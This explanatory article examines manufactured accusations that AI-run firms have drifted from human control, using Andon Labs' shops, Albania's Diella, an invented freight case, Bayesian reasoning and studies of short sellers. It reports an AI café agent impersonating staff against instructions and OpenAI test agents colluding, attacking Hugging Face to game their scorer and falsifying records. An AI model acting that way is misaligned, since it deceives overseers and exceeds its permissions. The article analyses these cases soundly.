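# Manufactured accusations that AI-run organizations have drifted from human direction

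## AI-run organizations, drift, and what makes an accusation manufactured

An AI-run organization is a firm or public agency in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, while humans set the aims and hold formal authority. Its owners, or the minister responsible for it, cannot follow every decision in real time, so they judge from outward signs whether it still does what they want. They fear drift, a lasting departure of the organization's conduct from what its legitimate human principals direct. A principal is anyone entitled to give the organization orders, such as its shareholders, its board or an elected government.

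Regulators, investors and reporters look for the same signs from outside the organization, and they know less about the innocent explanations. People who would gain from an organization's disgrace can exploit this. A competitor, political opponent, government or short seller (a trader who has bet on a falling share price) can point to the signs and allege drift in an organization that has followed its orders exactly. The accusation is manufactured if the accuser makes it for advantage and either knows it is false or misleading or does not care whether it is true.

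### The organizations that exist so far

Albania has the best-known example, though a doubtful one. The country's information-society agency built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government then made it a minister, as Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Its job was to fight corruption in public procurement. By its first anniversary, in September 2026, investigators were looking into the agency that built it over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation also concerns alleged links to a criminal group, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, a reprint of work by the investigative reporting network of that name. Prime Minister Edi Rama has stood by the project. He told the UN General Assembly that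 month that his government created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Diella's ministerial rank does not show that it makes the decisions. Unless Diella itself chooses who wins a tender, Albanian procurement is a human-run service that uses a prominent piece of software.

A shop in San Francisco comes closer. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, rented a retail space for three years and put an AI agent named Luna in charge of it, with a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and instructions to run it at a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and hours and hired the staff, as Stan (2026) describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. According to Fortune (2026), the lab's shops and cafés have no human decision-makers,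 with a lead agent acting as chief executive and sub-agents under it handling procurement, customers and logistics.

That description is open to dispute. After one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the attendance policy it had written and forgotten. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs everyone in the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who thinks humans still rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. It also quotes a clerk who feels almost as if he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna probably makes most of the routine decisions, while humans keep the ones that could hurt somebody. That still fits the definition, which leaves formal authority with people.

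These businesses are still small. The same lab's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. In a test that started on November 30, 2026, three leading models each launched five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All fifteen had lost money after 77 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. One of them, a printer of same-day funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503, according to the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. But the lab has begun to offer outsiders the platform on which it runs its own businesses, so there may soon be many more such firms, with owners who know less about AI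 than a safety startup does.

### Drift, and failures that are not drift

Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and by September Luna had run its $100,000 down to $60,000. Luna failed badly, but it was still trying to do what the lab had asked. Drift requires a lasting departure from the direction given, so one bad week or one misread instruction does not qualify.

Mona is a harder case. The agent posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing authority because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. Staff told it to stop, and it did it again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This was misconduct, and the second time it was also disobedience. Whether two episodes amount to a lasting departure from human direction is a matter of judgment. It would be accurate to report that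 the café's AI had impersonated staff against instructions, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the café had slipped out of its owners' control.

The word "legitimate" in the definition also matters. An AI system that helps a manager steal from the shareholders is obeying a human, but it has still drifted, because the manager has no right to give that order.

### An invented case, and five warning indicators

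Larkmoor Freight and its competitor, Pellgate Haulage, are invented companies. Larkmoor carries goods for supermarkets. AI systems set its prices, plan its routes, hire its drivers and pay its bills. A board of five people, answerable to about forty owners, sets the yearly aims and can switch the systems off. One spring, Pellgate tells reporters and Larkmoor's largest customer that Larkmoor's AI is hiding money from the owners. Pellgate has seen a list of payments, passed on by a shared supplier, that shows $4 million moving from Larkmoor's main account to a second account over three months. The second account does not appear in the quarterly summary that goes to the owners.

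In the basic version of the story, Larkmoor is innocent. The board approved the second account as a reserve for buying fuel, and the full annual accounts list it.

A warning indicator is a sign that people treat as evidence of drift. Five seem likely to matter most, and Larkmoor shows all of them even though it is innocent.

- Its decisions are opaque. The systems reprice thousands of loads a day and nobody can reconstruct the reason for each one. The difficulty starts at a much smaller scale. Sceptics on the forum Hacker News asked Andon Market for logs that separate human decisions from AI ones, and Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in the AI's voice, replied that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input.
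- It is growing fast. An organization that pursues size against its owners' wishes would grow fast, and so would one whose owners asked for growth and whose software can take on another hundred customers without hiring. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put its system Steve-001 in charge of them. One raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another remains 3% below its level at purchase, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. An accuser would mention only the first.
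- It earns unusual profits. Larkmoor pays no dispatchers, so its margin is twice Pellgate's. With so many AI-run shops losing money, a profitable one is bound to look odd beside its peers, and a real cost advantage can look much like fraud from outside.
- It resists audit. Pellgate calls for an outside inspector with full access to the pricing system. Larkmoor refuses, since anyone who learned how it prices could underbid it on every contract.
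- It makes transfers that outsiders cannot explain, the $4 million among them. Mona's purchases for the café included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. On a bank statement such payments might suggest that somebody was siphoning off money through a friendly supplier. The explanation was that the agent reasons badly about kitchens.

A sign of this kind is evidence of drift only to the extent that drift produces it more often than ordinary business does, and ordinary business readily produces all five. The signs also occur together, since the automation that makes Larkmoor's decisions hard to follow also lets it grow and cuts its costs. An accuser who lists opacity, growth and profit as three separate grounds for suspicion is mostly counting one fact three times. Because nearly any successful AI-run firm will show two or three of the five signs, an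 accuser can pick the target first and look for the signs afterwards.

### Why people would believe it

A claim that a company's software is working against its owners now needs an answer, because AI agents at OpenAI did something close to that in July 2026. A few years ago, most people would have dismissed such a claim as science fiction.

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep separate. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible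 to solve honestly. They wanted to trick the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed the work further down. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said the agents had built an organization.

This case had real warning signs, and people saw some of them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, responders traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company took the compromised service offline on July 5 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. Anyone who wants overseers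 to take indicators seriously can rightly cite this sequence.

A fabricator can cite it too. Suppose Pellgate adds one accurate sentence to its press release, saying that independent investigators have caught AI agents colluding and falsifying their own records. Although the sentence isn't about Larkmoor, it makes the charge sound like another instance of a known pattern. It also discredits Larkmoor's defence in advance, because Larkmoor would naturally respond by producing its systems' logs. Pellgate could cite other incidents as well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar ones, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

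The findings support less than such a press release would claim. The agents falsified material in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the falsifications the team saw were easy-to-notice tests, that the team did not see agents succeed in altering the master record, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The investigators also acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident shows that groups of agents can act together against their instructions and can try to hide it, but it does not show how often AI-run companies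 do so, which someone weighing the charge against Larkmoor would need to know.

It also shows that a company can cooperate a good deal with an audit and still have an ordinary commercial reason for keeping something back. OpenAI invited the investigators in and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning they could publish, to protect its intellectual property.

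### Three tests

Whether an accusation is manufactured depends on three questions, and it has to meet all three tests.

An accusation meets the falsity test if it is false or misleading. "Larkmoor's AI is hiding money from its owners" is false in the basic version, since the board approved the account and the annual accounts show it. A true statement can also mislead. If Pellgate says only that $4 million went into an account missing from the quarterly summary, and leaves out the board approval it knows about, readers will believe the same falsehood.

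An accuser meets the knowledge test if they know this or do not care. Not caring includes choosing not to check when they could have. For example, Pellgate's managers would meet the test if they had Larkmoor's annual accounts on file and told their staff not to open them before the press release went out, even if the managers never learned the truth.

The advantage test comes next, and an accusation meets it if the accuser made it in order to gain something. Pellgate wants the supermarket contract. Standing to gain is not enough, since almost everyone who knows a trade well enough to spot misconduct in it also competes, works or invests in it.

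Some of the tests are easier for an outsider to apply than others. Documents are often enough to establish whether an accusation is false, and contracts, share positions and campaign calendars give a fair idea of whether the accuser stood to gain. Knowledge is the hardest to prove because it depends on what the accuser believed, and any evidence of that is usually in the accuser's own files. Calling an accusation "manufactured" is therefore a serious accusation that needs its own evidence. An organization that really has drifted has a strong motive to call its critics liars, and that claim can itself meet all three tests for a manufactured accusation.

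If Pellgate is AI-run too, the knowledge test needs restating, because it makes little sense to ask what a pricing system believes about its rival. One can ask instead whether the system's inputs included the contrary facts when it drafted the accusation, and whether any human at Pellgate read the draft. The answers may be easier to prove than a human's state of mind, if Pellgate kept the records.

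### Accusations that look similar

Small changes to the Larkmoor story produce accusations that deserve quite different treatment.

Suppose Pellgate's analyst sees the payments and writes to Larkmoor to ask about them. She gets no answer for two weeks, finds nothing in the documents she can obtain, and publishes her suspicion along with her reasons for it. The accusation is false and Pellgate would profit from it, but it is an honest mistake, because she believed it and had tried to check it. If Larkmoor then sends her the board minutes and Pellgate keeps repeating the charge, the accusation becomes a manufactured one, even if its wording stays the same.

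Now suppose the board never approved the account. Larkmoor's systems opened it on their own and left it out of every quarterly and annual report. Pellgate finds out and makes it public only because it wants the contract. The accusation comes from a rival, but it is true, and the owners are better off hearing it whatever Pellgate's motives. A rule that screened out accusers by motive would discard this warning along with the false ones.

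A selective but accurate account falls between these. Pellgate reports the hidden account but omits Larkmoor's punctual deliveries and rising dividends. A reader who learned those facts would still conclude that the systems were hiding money. In the innocent version, a reader who learned of the board's approval would drop that conclusion. To tell selection from deception, one can add the missing facts and check whether the accusation still holds. Accurate statements published for gain, such as those of honest short sellers, pass this test.

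Or Pellgate might send Larkmoor's payment system a forged instruction, wait for the system to move the money, and truthfully report that the money moved. The accuser has then made the accusation true, and deceives by presenting the result as the target's own drift.

Suppose Pellgate invents the whole story, including the payments, and it happens to be true. Under the three tests, this accusation is not manufactured because it is not false. Pellgate behaved just as badly as in the basic version, and a court or regulator might well want to punish it. But the definition is meant to identify harm to innocent organizations, and in this version Larkmoor is not innocent.

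### The accusations made so far

Critics of the near-examples have mostly accused people of hiding behind an AI, rather than accusing the AI of drifting from human direction. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. That charge, true or not, is against the people behind the system and doesn't allege that the software has stopped obeying them. Critics of Andon Market complain that humans still approve everything and that the AI's independence is a stunt. To accept an accusation of drift, the public would have to believe that people have lost control of the AI, which will be easier to believe once AI systems visibly run companies that matter.

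None of these cases is a manufactured accusation of drift against an AI-run organization, though one may have occurred elsewhere. Larkmoor is invented, so it provides no evidence. Evidence about how such accusations work in practice, and how often they succeed, has to come from human-run companies and agencies and from disputes among AI developers. That evidence applies best when the accuser's incentives are the same whoever runs the target, and less well when the defence depends on a human manager who can testify about why the money was moved.

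## How much an accusation from an interested party proves

Pellgate wants Larkmoor's supermarket contract, so it has a reason to accuse Larkmoor whether or not Larkmoor's systems have drifted. Its accusation is evidence of drift only to the extent that Pellgate would be more likely to accuse a drifted competitor than an innocent one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this.

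### Bayes' rule for Larkmoor

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If 1 firm in 100 has drifted, the odds of drift are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if drift has occurred than if it has not, and the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of drift after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

This example assumes that 1 in 100 firms like Larkmoor has drifted, which gives starting odds of 1 to 99. A trade reporter with no stake in the matter would accuse a firm in 60% of drift cases and, by mistake, in 2% of innocent ones. The reporter's accusation has a likelihood ratio of 60/2, or 30, so it raises the odds of drift to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. Pellgate would accuse a firm in 70% of drift cases and 40% of innocent ones. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, so it raises the odds only to 1.75 to 99, a probability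 of under 2%.

The same calculation in counts, for 10,000 firms of which 100 have drifted:

| Accuser | Drifted firms accused (of 100) | Innocent firms accused (of 9,900) | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested reporter | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Competitor | 70 | 3,960 | 1.7% |

Pellgate catches more of the drifted firms than the reporter does. Its word is worth little because it also accuses 3,960 innocent ones.

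These rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured them for AI-run firms, and they are hard to measure anywhere. Lee and Suen (2020) point out in *Credibility of Crime Allegations* that published estimates of the share of sexual crime reports that are false range from 1.5% to 90%. The starting probability is also uncertain, and it affects the result a good deal. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the reporter's accusation would raise the probability to 77% and Pellgate's would raise it to 16%. Pellgate's accurate sentence about OpenAI's agents would persuade readers by making them assume a higher starting probability.

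More accusers strengthen an accusation only if they are independent, so competitors who have all read Pellgate's press release count as one accuser. About six competitors like Pellgate, each reaching its own conclusion from its own information, would together provide as much evidence as one disinterested reporter.

### Evidence that others can check

Pellgate's motive gives it a reason to accuse innocent firms, which weakens its bare accusation but not a bank record. Suppose Pellgate hands over the number of the second account, and an auditor confirms with the bank that the account exists and with the board that nobody approved it. Suppose also that unapproved accounts of this size are found in half of drifted firms and, because of clerical lapses, in 0.5% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the probability of drift rises to about 50%, as it would if the tip had come from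 a disinterested source.

That holds only if Pellgate did not cause the payments itself, and only if the auditor allows for how Pellgate found them. Suppose an innocent firm has a 5% chance in any given month of making a transfer that looks this odd from outside. An odd transfer in a month picked at random would be fairly informative. But a competitor that searches two years of statements and publishes the worst month has a 71% chance of finding one in an innocent firm. The auditor can correct for this by reading all 24 months, including the ones Pellgate left out. The problem is larger with an AI-run firm, because a hostile reader who gets hold of its logs can search thousands of decisions a day for one that looks sinister, but an honest auditor can use the same logs to check the accusation.

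### When a false accusation pays

Let p be the chance that somebody acts on an accusation and G what the accuser gains if they do. Let c be the cost of making it, q the chance that it is exposed as false, and F the penalty on exposure. An accuser who cares only about expected profit will make a false accusation when

pG > c + qF

Suppose the supermarket contract is worth $3 million to Pellgate and the accusation has a 10% chance of winning it, so pG is $300,000. Lawyers and publicity cost $40,000. Pellgate puts the chance of exposure at 5%, and exposure would cost it $2 million in damages and lost business, which adds an expected $100,000. The lie has an expected cost of $140,000 and an expected gain of $300,000. It would become unprofitable if the chance of exposure rose above 13% or the chance of winning the contract fell below about 5%.

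An accusation can benefit the accuser even if nobody believes it. A supermarket that can switch hauliers cheaply may do so over a 2% risk of scandal. The gain can also last after the truth comes out, since the supermarket may already have signed with Pellgate.

Experiments suggest that politicians' reputations can also stay damaged after a fake is exposed. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact checks by journalists reduced the harm. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fake clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who recognized them as fake. A charge about a freight company's payments would normally come as text and documents, so Dan's result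 is mildly reassuring for Larkmoor's public image. It is less reassuring about a nervous customer, who can choose another haulier.

The overseers partly control the chance p, which creates a feedback loop. For example, a regulator might open an anonymous hotline. At first only disinterested people use it, with the reporter's rates of 60% and 2%, and a call raises the probability of drift to 23%. The regulator then begins suspending contracts after every call. Competitors can now make money from a call, so some start accusing innocent firms. When the rate of accusation among innocent firms reaches 10%, a call brings the probability of drift to under 6%, and at 40%, a call hardly changes it. The honest callers are as careful as before, but the regulator cannot tell them from the rest, so their calls become weaker evidence too. If some of them notice this and stop calling, the remaining calls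 are even weaker evidence.

A regulator can discourage false accusations by no longer acting on those made without evidence, since competitors then stop profiting from them and gradually stop calling the hotline. This may restore the credibility of honest callers, but the regulator is by then ignoring them too. Asking every caller for something checkable works better, because a true accuser can usually supply it more easily than a false one.

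### What formal models add

Economists have modelled how overseers, accusers and the accused adjust to one another. Their models concern crime and misconduct by people, and some of the assumptions fit AI-run firms badly.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) explains why an accusation is better evidence when the accuser suffers if it fails. In its simplest case, a single witness knows whether an offence took place. The witness wants an offender punished, may also hold a grudge against the accused or feel some affinity for them, and faces retaliation or stigma if the accusation fails. Suppose grudges follow a standard bell curve and the wish to see an offender punished is worth one unit on the same scale. If the witness loses nothing when an accusation fails, the paper's formulas imply that 84% of witnesses to a real offence accuse, as do 50%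 of those who saw none. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, almost as low as Pellgate's. If the witness instead loses one unit when an accusation fails, and the judge convicts after one accusation in four, the rates fall to 2.3% and 0.13%, and the ratio rises to 17.

The drawback is that nearly 98% of witnesses stay silent. Pei and Strulovici accept this because the potential offender in their model weighs the punishment before acting. As the punishment grows, accusations become arbitrarily informative and offences arbitrarily rare. The same deterrence is unreliable in an AI-run firm. A fine on Larkmoor's owners may have no effect on a pricing system that has stopped pursuing the owners' aims. In that case, the witnesses' silence makes the remaining accusations more credible without preventing any drift.

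*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) is about retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. An overseer wants to use unverifiable reports from a monitor, such as an employee, but the accused can threaten to punish the monitor if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes only after a report, every intervention reveals that the monitor reported, so the accused can tie the punishment to reporting. An overseer who is too responsive to reports therefore ends up receiving none, and a lack of reports may be a sign of fear. The remedy is to make interventions less revealing by sometimes inspecting without a report and sometimes not acting on one.

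Blurring also makes false accusations less useful, because a false accuser gains only the increase in the chance of action. If Larkmoor faces a 20% chance of inspection anyway and Pellgate's accusation raises it to 30%, Pellgate has gained only ten percentage points. The threat of retaliation carries over to AI-run firms fairly easily, since a system that handles a firm's purchasing could drop a complaining supplier without a manager's order.

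#### Who speaks first

Lee and Suen study a problem close to Pellgate's, which is how an unverifiable accusation can be informative when liars gain as much from it as honest people do. In their model, the accused is either guilty or innocent and is active for two periods. In each period, a guilty person may harm a victim, while an innocent person may encounter a libeler, someone with a grudge. Victims and libelers benefit equally from an arrest, and the burden of reporting varies over the same range for both. They differ only because offenders tend to reoffend, which gives a victim more reason than a libeler to expect that someone else can corroborate the story.

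The timing of an accusation helps a little to distinguish victims from libelers. In the equilibrium Lee and Suen focus on, the authorities act only when two people accuse. Going first is worthwhile only if someone else is likely to follow, and victims are more confident that someone will. Suppose a victim puts the chance of another victim at 60%, a libeler puts the chance of another libeler at 20%, and neither minds waiting for the result. Under the equilibrium condition, 45% of victims and 17% of libelers then accuse at once. The odds that a prompt accuser is a victim are therefore about 2.6 times what they would be if both groups behaved alike.

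A late accusation is weaker evidence than a prompt one, because false accusers are more likely than real victims to wait until someone else has taken the risk. With the same numbers, a prompt accusation followed by a late one counts for about two thirds as much as two prompt ones. This gives some support to public suspicion of people who come forward late, though many real victims wait for the same reason.

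Lee and Suen also looked at an online escrow that several American universities had adopted for reports of sexual misconduct. The escrow holds each report until a second person names the same offender. This removes the reason to wait for someone else to come forward first, but two reports released by the escrow are less credible than two made openly. Anyone designing a similar system for complaints about AI-run firms would need to allow for this lower credibility.

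Whether the main result applies to drift depends on who is more confident that others will make the same accusation, an honest accuser or a liar. A drifted firm probably wrongs many people in the same way, since the same software deals with all its suppliers. A cheated supplier can therefore reasonably guess that there are others, which favours the honest accuser. But if a competitor such as Pellgate, before going public, has arranged for a second haulier to repeat its charge, it can be surer of corroboration than any real victim, and the liar then has the advantage of going first.

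#### Several weak charges

Accusers often bring several charges, none of them strong. Pei and Strulovici compare judging such charges separately with pooling them. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 80% on each of two unrelated charges, and a judge convicts only above 90%. If the judge considers each charge separately, the accused is acquitted of both. But the probability that the accused did at least one of the two things is 96%, so the judge convicts if the charges are pooled.

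Pooling would be sensible if the charges and the evidence stayed the same whichever rule the judge used, but in Pei and Strulovici's model the offender and the witnesses react to the rule. When the punishment is severe, a judge who pools convicts only if both witnesses accuse, so an offender who knows this commits at most one offence. Someone who witnesses an offence therefore expects the other witness to have seen nothing and to stay quiet, which would leave the accuser alone and exposed to retaliation. Someone who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other witness to accuse, and so more reason to add a false accusation. As the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio of even a double accusation falls towards 1, and offences become frequent. Adding more witnesses makes the combined reports even less informative, although each witness accuses more often.

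When the judge considers each charge separately, one witness's prospects no longer depend on what the other saw. Accusations become highly informative again and offences become rare. In the later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), pooling the charges reduces the maximum number of crimes but raises the expected frequency of crime.

An overseer who concludes that something must be wrong at Larkmoor because it is opaque, fast-growing and secretive is pooling. Pei and Strulovici's result is a reason to ask which specific act the evidence supports. But the result assumes an offender who rations misconduct to stay below the threshold. A system that drifts because its goals are flawed would more likely misbehave in many areas, and a second complaint would then corroborate the first, as Lee and Suen assume. A system that can hide its conduct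 from overseers might well ration its misconduct. Nobody knows which kind would be more common in AI-run firms, so it is hard to say in general how much a second complaint proves.

### True accusations dismissed as manufactured

An overseer who knows all this may overcorrect and throw away everything competitors send in. In the example with 10,000 firms, that would discard 70 correct warnings out of a possible 100. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2020, had for years dismissed true accusations as the work of speculators.

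An accusation with only a 1.7% chance of being true can still justify a cheap check. If undetected drift at Larkmoor would cost its owners $1 million, the expected loss after Pellgate's accusation is about $17,000, so an overseer could reasonably spend $5,000 to look at the board minutes. Suspending a contract at a cost of $500,000 would make sense only if the probability of drift were at least 50%.

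The accused has an incentive to discourage even a quick check by calling the accusation a fabrication. Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

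Each participant was shown a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but some participants in two of the studies watched it on video. In four of the studies, the politician either made no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim appealed to general uncertainty about what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents. The second version is the closest to a firm claiming that a competitor made the story up.

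Both versions raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Pooled across the studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, which political psychologists would call small to medium effects. In the first study, 44% of those who read the scandal and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed to the politician.

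Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four comparisons showed a significant gain, which was 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents just after the 2022 elections.

Whether the lie changed what people believed is less clear. The earlier studies found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth study asked more directly whether the politician had really said the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Some participants may just have liked a politician who hit back. In a separate study, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. So the dividend may come as much from denying firmly as from the existence of fakes. In one study, a fact check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain, although that gain was borderline to begin with.

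A later experiment found a larger effect, this time for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either the politician's apology or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologized. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

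This experiment is not a straightforward replication, because no group saw the video without a reply. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so part of the gap is presumably due to the harm done by confessing. Only about a sixth of the total effect came from people believing the video was fake. The two experiments are compatible if lying about a video helps a politician more than confessing does, but little more than staying silent.

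For drift, the results on written reports matter most, since the evidence would mainly be logs, ledgers and correspondence. False claims of fabrication worked best against this kind of material. But the participants were judging politicians' remarks in a survey, with nothing at stake and no way to check, whereas an owner with money in Larkmoor can ask for the bank statements. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with a company as the accused, let alone one run by AI.

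### "The accuser profits, so the claim is false"

Larkmoor's defenders would first reply that Pellgate's claim must be false because Pellgate stands to profit. This argument has several steps, and some are worse than others.

The argument begins with the premise that Pellgate profits if people believe the claim. This is often true, but it is irrelevant to what Larkmoor's systems did.

The premise that people will make a profitable claim whether or not it is true is partly right, and it explains why Pellgate accuses 40% of innocent firms. But a true accusation is usually easier to support and carries less risk of exposure, so accusing a guilty firm is more likely to be profitable. Even an accuser driven purely by profit should therefore prefer true accusations where it can find them. Pellgate's accusations would carry no information only if it accused guilty and innocent firms at exactly the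 same rate.

Suppose Pellgate was equally likely to make the accusation whether or not the organization had drifted. The accusation would not be evidence either way, so it would not show that the claim was false. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of drift at 1%, where it was before the accusation. The claim would very probably be false, but only because drift is rare, so someone who thought drift was common could not draw the same conclusion.

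Pellgate's profit would be a reason to think its accusation false only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that Pellgate was more likely to accuse an innocent firm than a drifted one. This could happen, since a competitor might leave a drifted firm alone because its systems are ruining it anyway, and take legal action against a healthy one instead. If Pellgate accused 20% of drifted firms and 40% of innocent ones, its accusation would halve the probability of drift to 0.5%. But showing that Pellgate behaves this way would take evidence about which firms it accuses, beyond the fact that it profits.

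The same argument would also discredit Larkmoor's denial, since Larkmoor profits from being believed too. Innocent and drifted firms would both deny the charge, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. Dated board minutes approving the account would be much stronger evidence, because a firm whose systems had opened the account on their own could seldom produce them.

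## Short sellers who profit from suspicion

Larkmoor has about forty owners and no listed shares, so nobody can bet against it on a stock exchange. If it went public, a stranger with no interest in haulage could profit from the accusation Pellgate invented. The share price would only have to stay down until the stranger closed the trade, perhaps an hour or two, whereas Pellgate needs the supermarket to doubt Larkmoor for long enough to sign another contract.

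### How the trade works

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose Larkmoor's shares trade at $40, and a trader borrows 50,000 of them and sells them for $2 million. If the price drops to $37.80, buying them back costs $1.89 million and the trader keeps $110,000, less fees. If the price rises, the trader loses money, and the potential loss has no limit.

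A put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, is a cheaper way to make the same bet. If the right to sell at $40 until Friday costs 80 cents a share, a trader can buy options on 250,000 shares for $200,000. If the price falls to $37.80, each option is worth $2.20 and the trader makes a profit of $350,000. If the price has not fallen by Friday, the options expire and the trader loses the whole $200,000. Someone who can make the price fall on a chosen day therefore has a large advantage over other buyers.

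Short-and-distort means making a bet like this, then spreading false or misleading claims to bring the price down. On Monday the trader buys the options. On Tuesday morning, under an invented name, the trader publishes the list of payments and alleges that Larkmoor's AI is hiding money from its owners. Some shareholders sell because they believe the allegation, others because they expect the first group to sell, and trading programs that scan headlines may sell before either. The trader cashes in the options that afternoon. Larkmoor's directors find the minutes on Wednesday, their lawyers approve a statement on Thursday, and by the next Monday the shares are back at $40. The lie is attractive under the payoff condition set out earlier, because the trader profits before it is exposed and loses little afterward if nobody can find the trader.

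The trader can also profit without anyone thinking the charge is probably true. Suppose drift would destroy 60% of Larkmoor's value, and investors start by giving it a 1% chance. If the report raises that to 10%, the shares are worth about $37.80, so an investor can be 90% sure that Larkmoor is innocent and still sell. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of 11. If investors gave the report only the weight that Pellgate's accusation deserved, a ratio of 1.75, the shares would fall by 18 cents and the trader would lose most of the money spent on options.

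### The evidence from Seeking Alpha

In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts looked for this pattern in real markets. He collected every article that Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis, filed under "Short Ideas" from 2010 to 2017. He dropped articles that followed another on the same company within a week, and articles on companies worth less than $2 billion, whose prices react too slowly to show a clean rebound. He counted an author as pseudonymous only if three hired workers agreed that the author's profile identified nobody. He then matched pseudonymous attacks with real-name attacks on companies of similar size, profitability, industry and volatility, which left 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

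Share prices fell about 1% more than the wider market would explain when either kind of attack appeared. They showed no sign of rebounding after the real-name attacks, but after the pseudonymous ones the average fall shrank from 1.06% to 0.73% by the fifth trading day, a recovery of about 31%. Mitts puts the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion.

That total is large because the companies are large and the attacks numerous. The average is about $12 million per attack, less than 0.6% of the value of the smallest company in the sample. The two groups also differ only modestly in how often prices reversed. By one of Mitts's measures, prices reversed after about 50% of real-name attacks and 55% of pseudonymous ones, and reversed by more than two percentage points after 33% and 37%, respectively. A share price that rebounds after a single anonymous attack is therefore very weak evidence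 that anyone rigged it.

The options data are more suspicious. Call options, the reverse of puts, give the right to buy and gain value when the price rises. On the day of a pseudonymous attack, the number of outstanding calls fell by about 7% relative to puts, compared with the real-name attacks. Between the second and fifth days, as prices recovered, the balance moved about 8% the other way. The figures for outstanding contracts lag by a day, so some of the puts counted on publication day must have been traded the day before. Only the author, anyone the author had tipped off and perhaps the website's editors knew then that the article was coming. The website bars its editors from trading on that knowledge.

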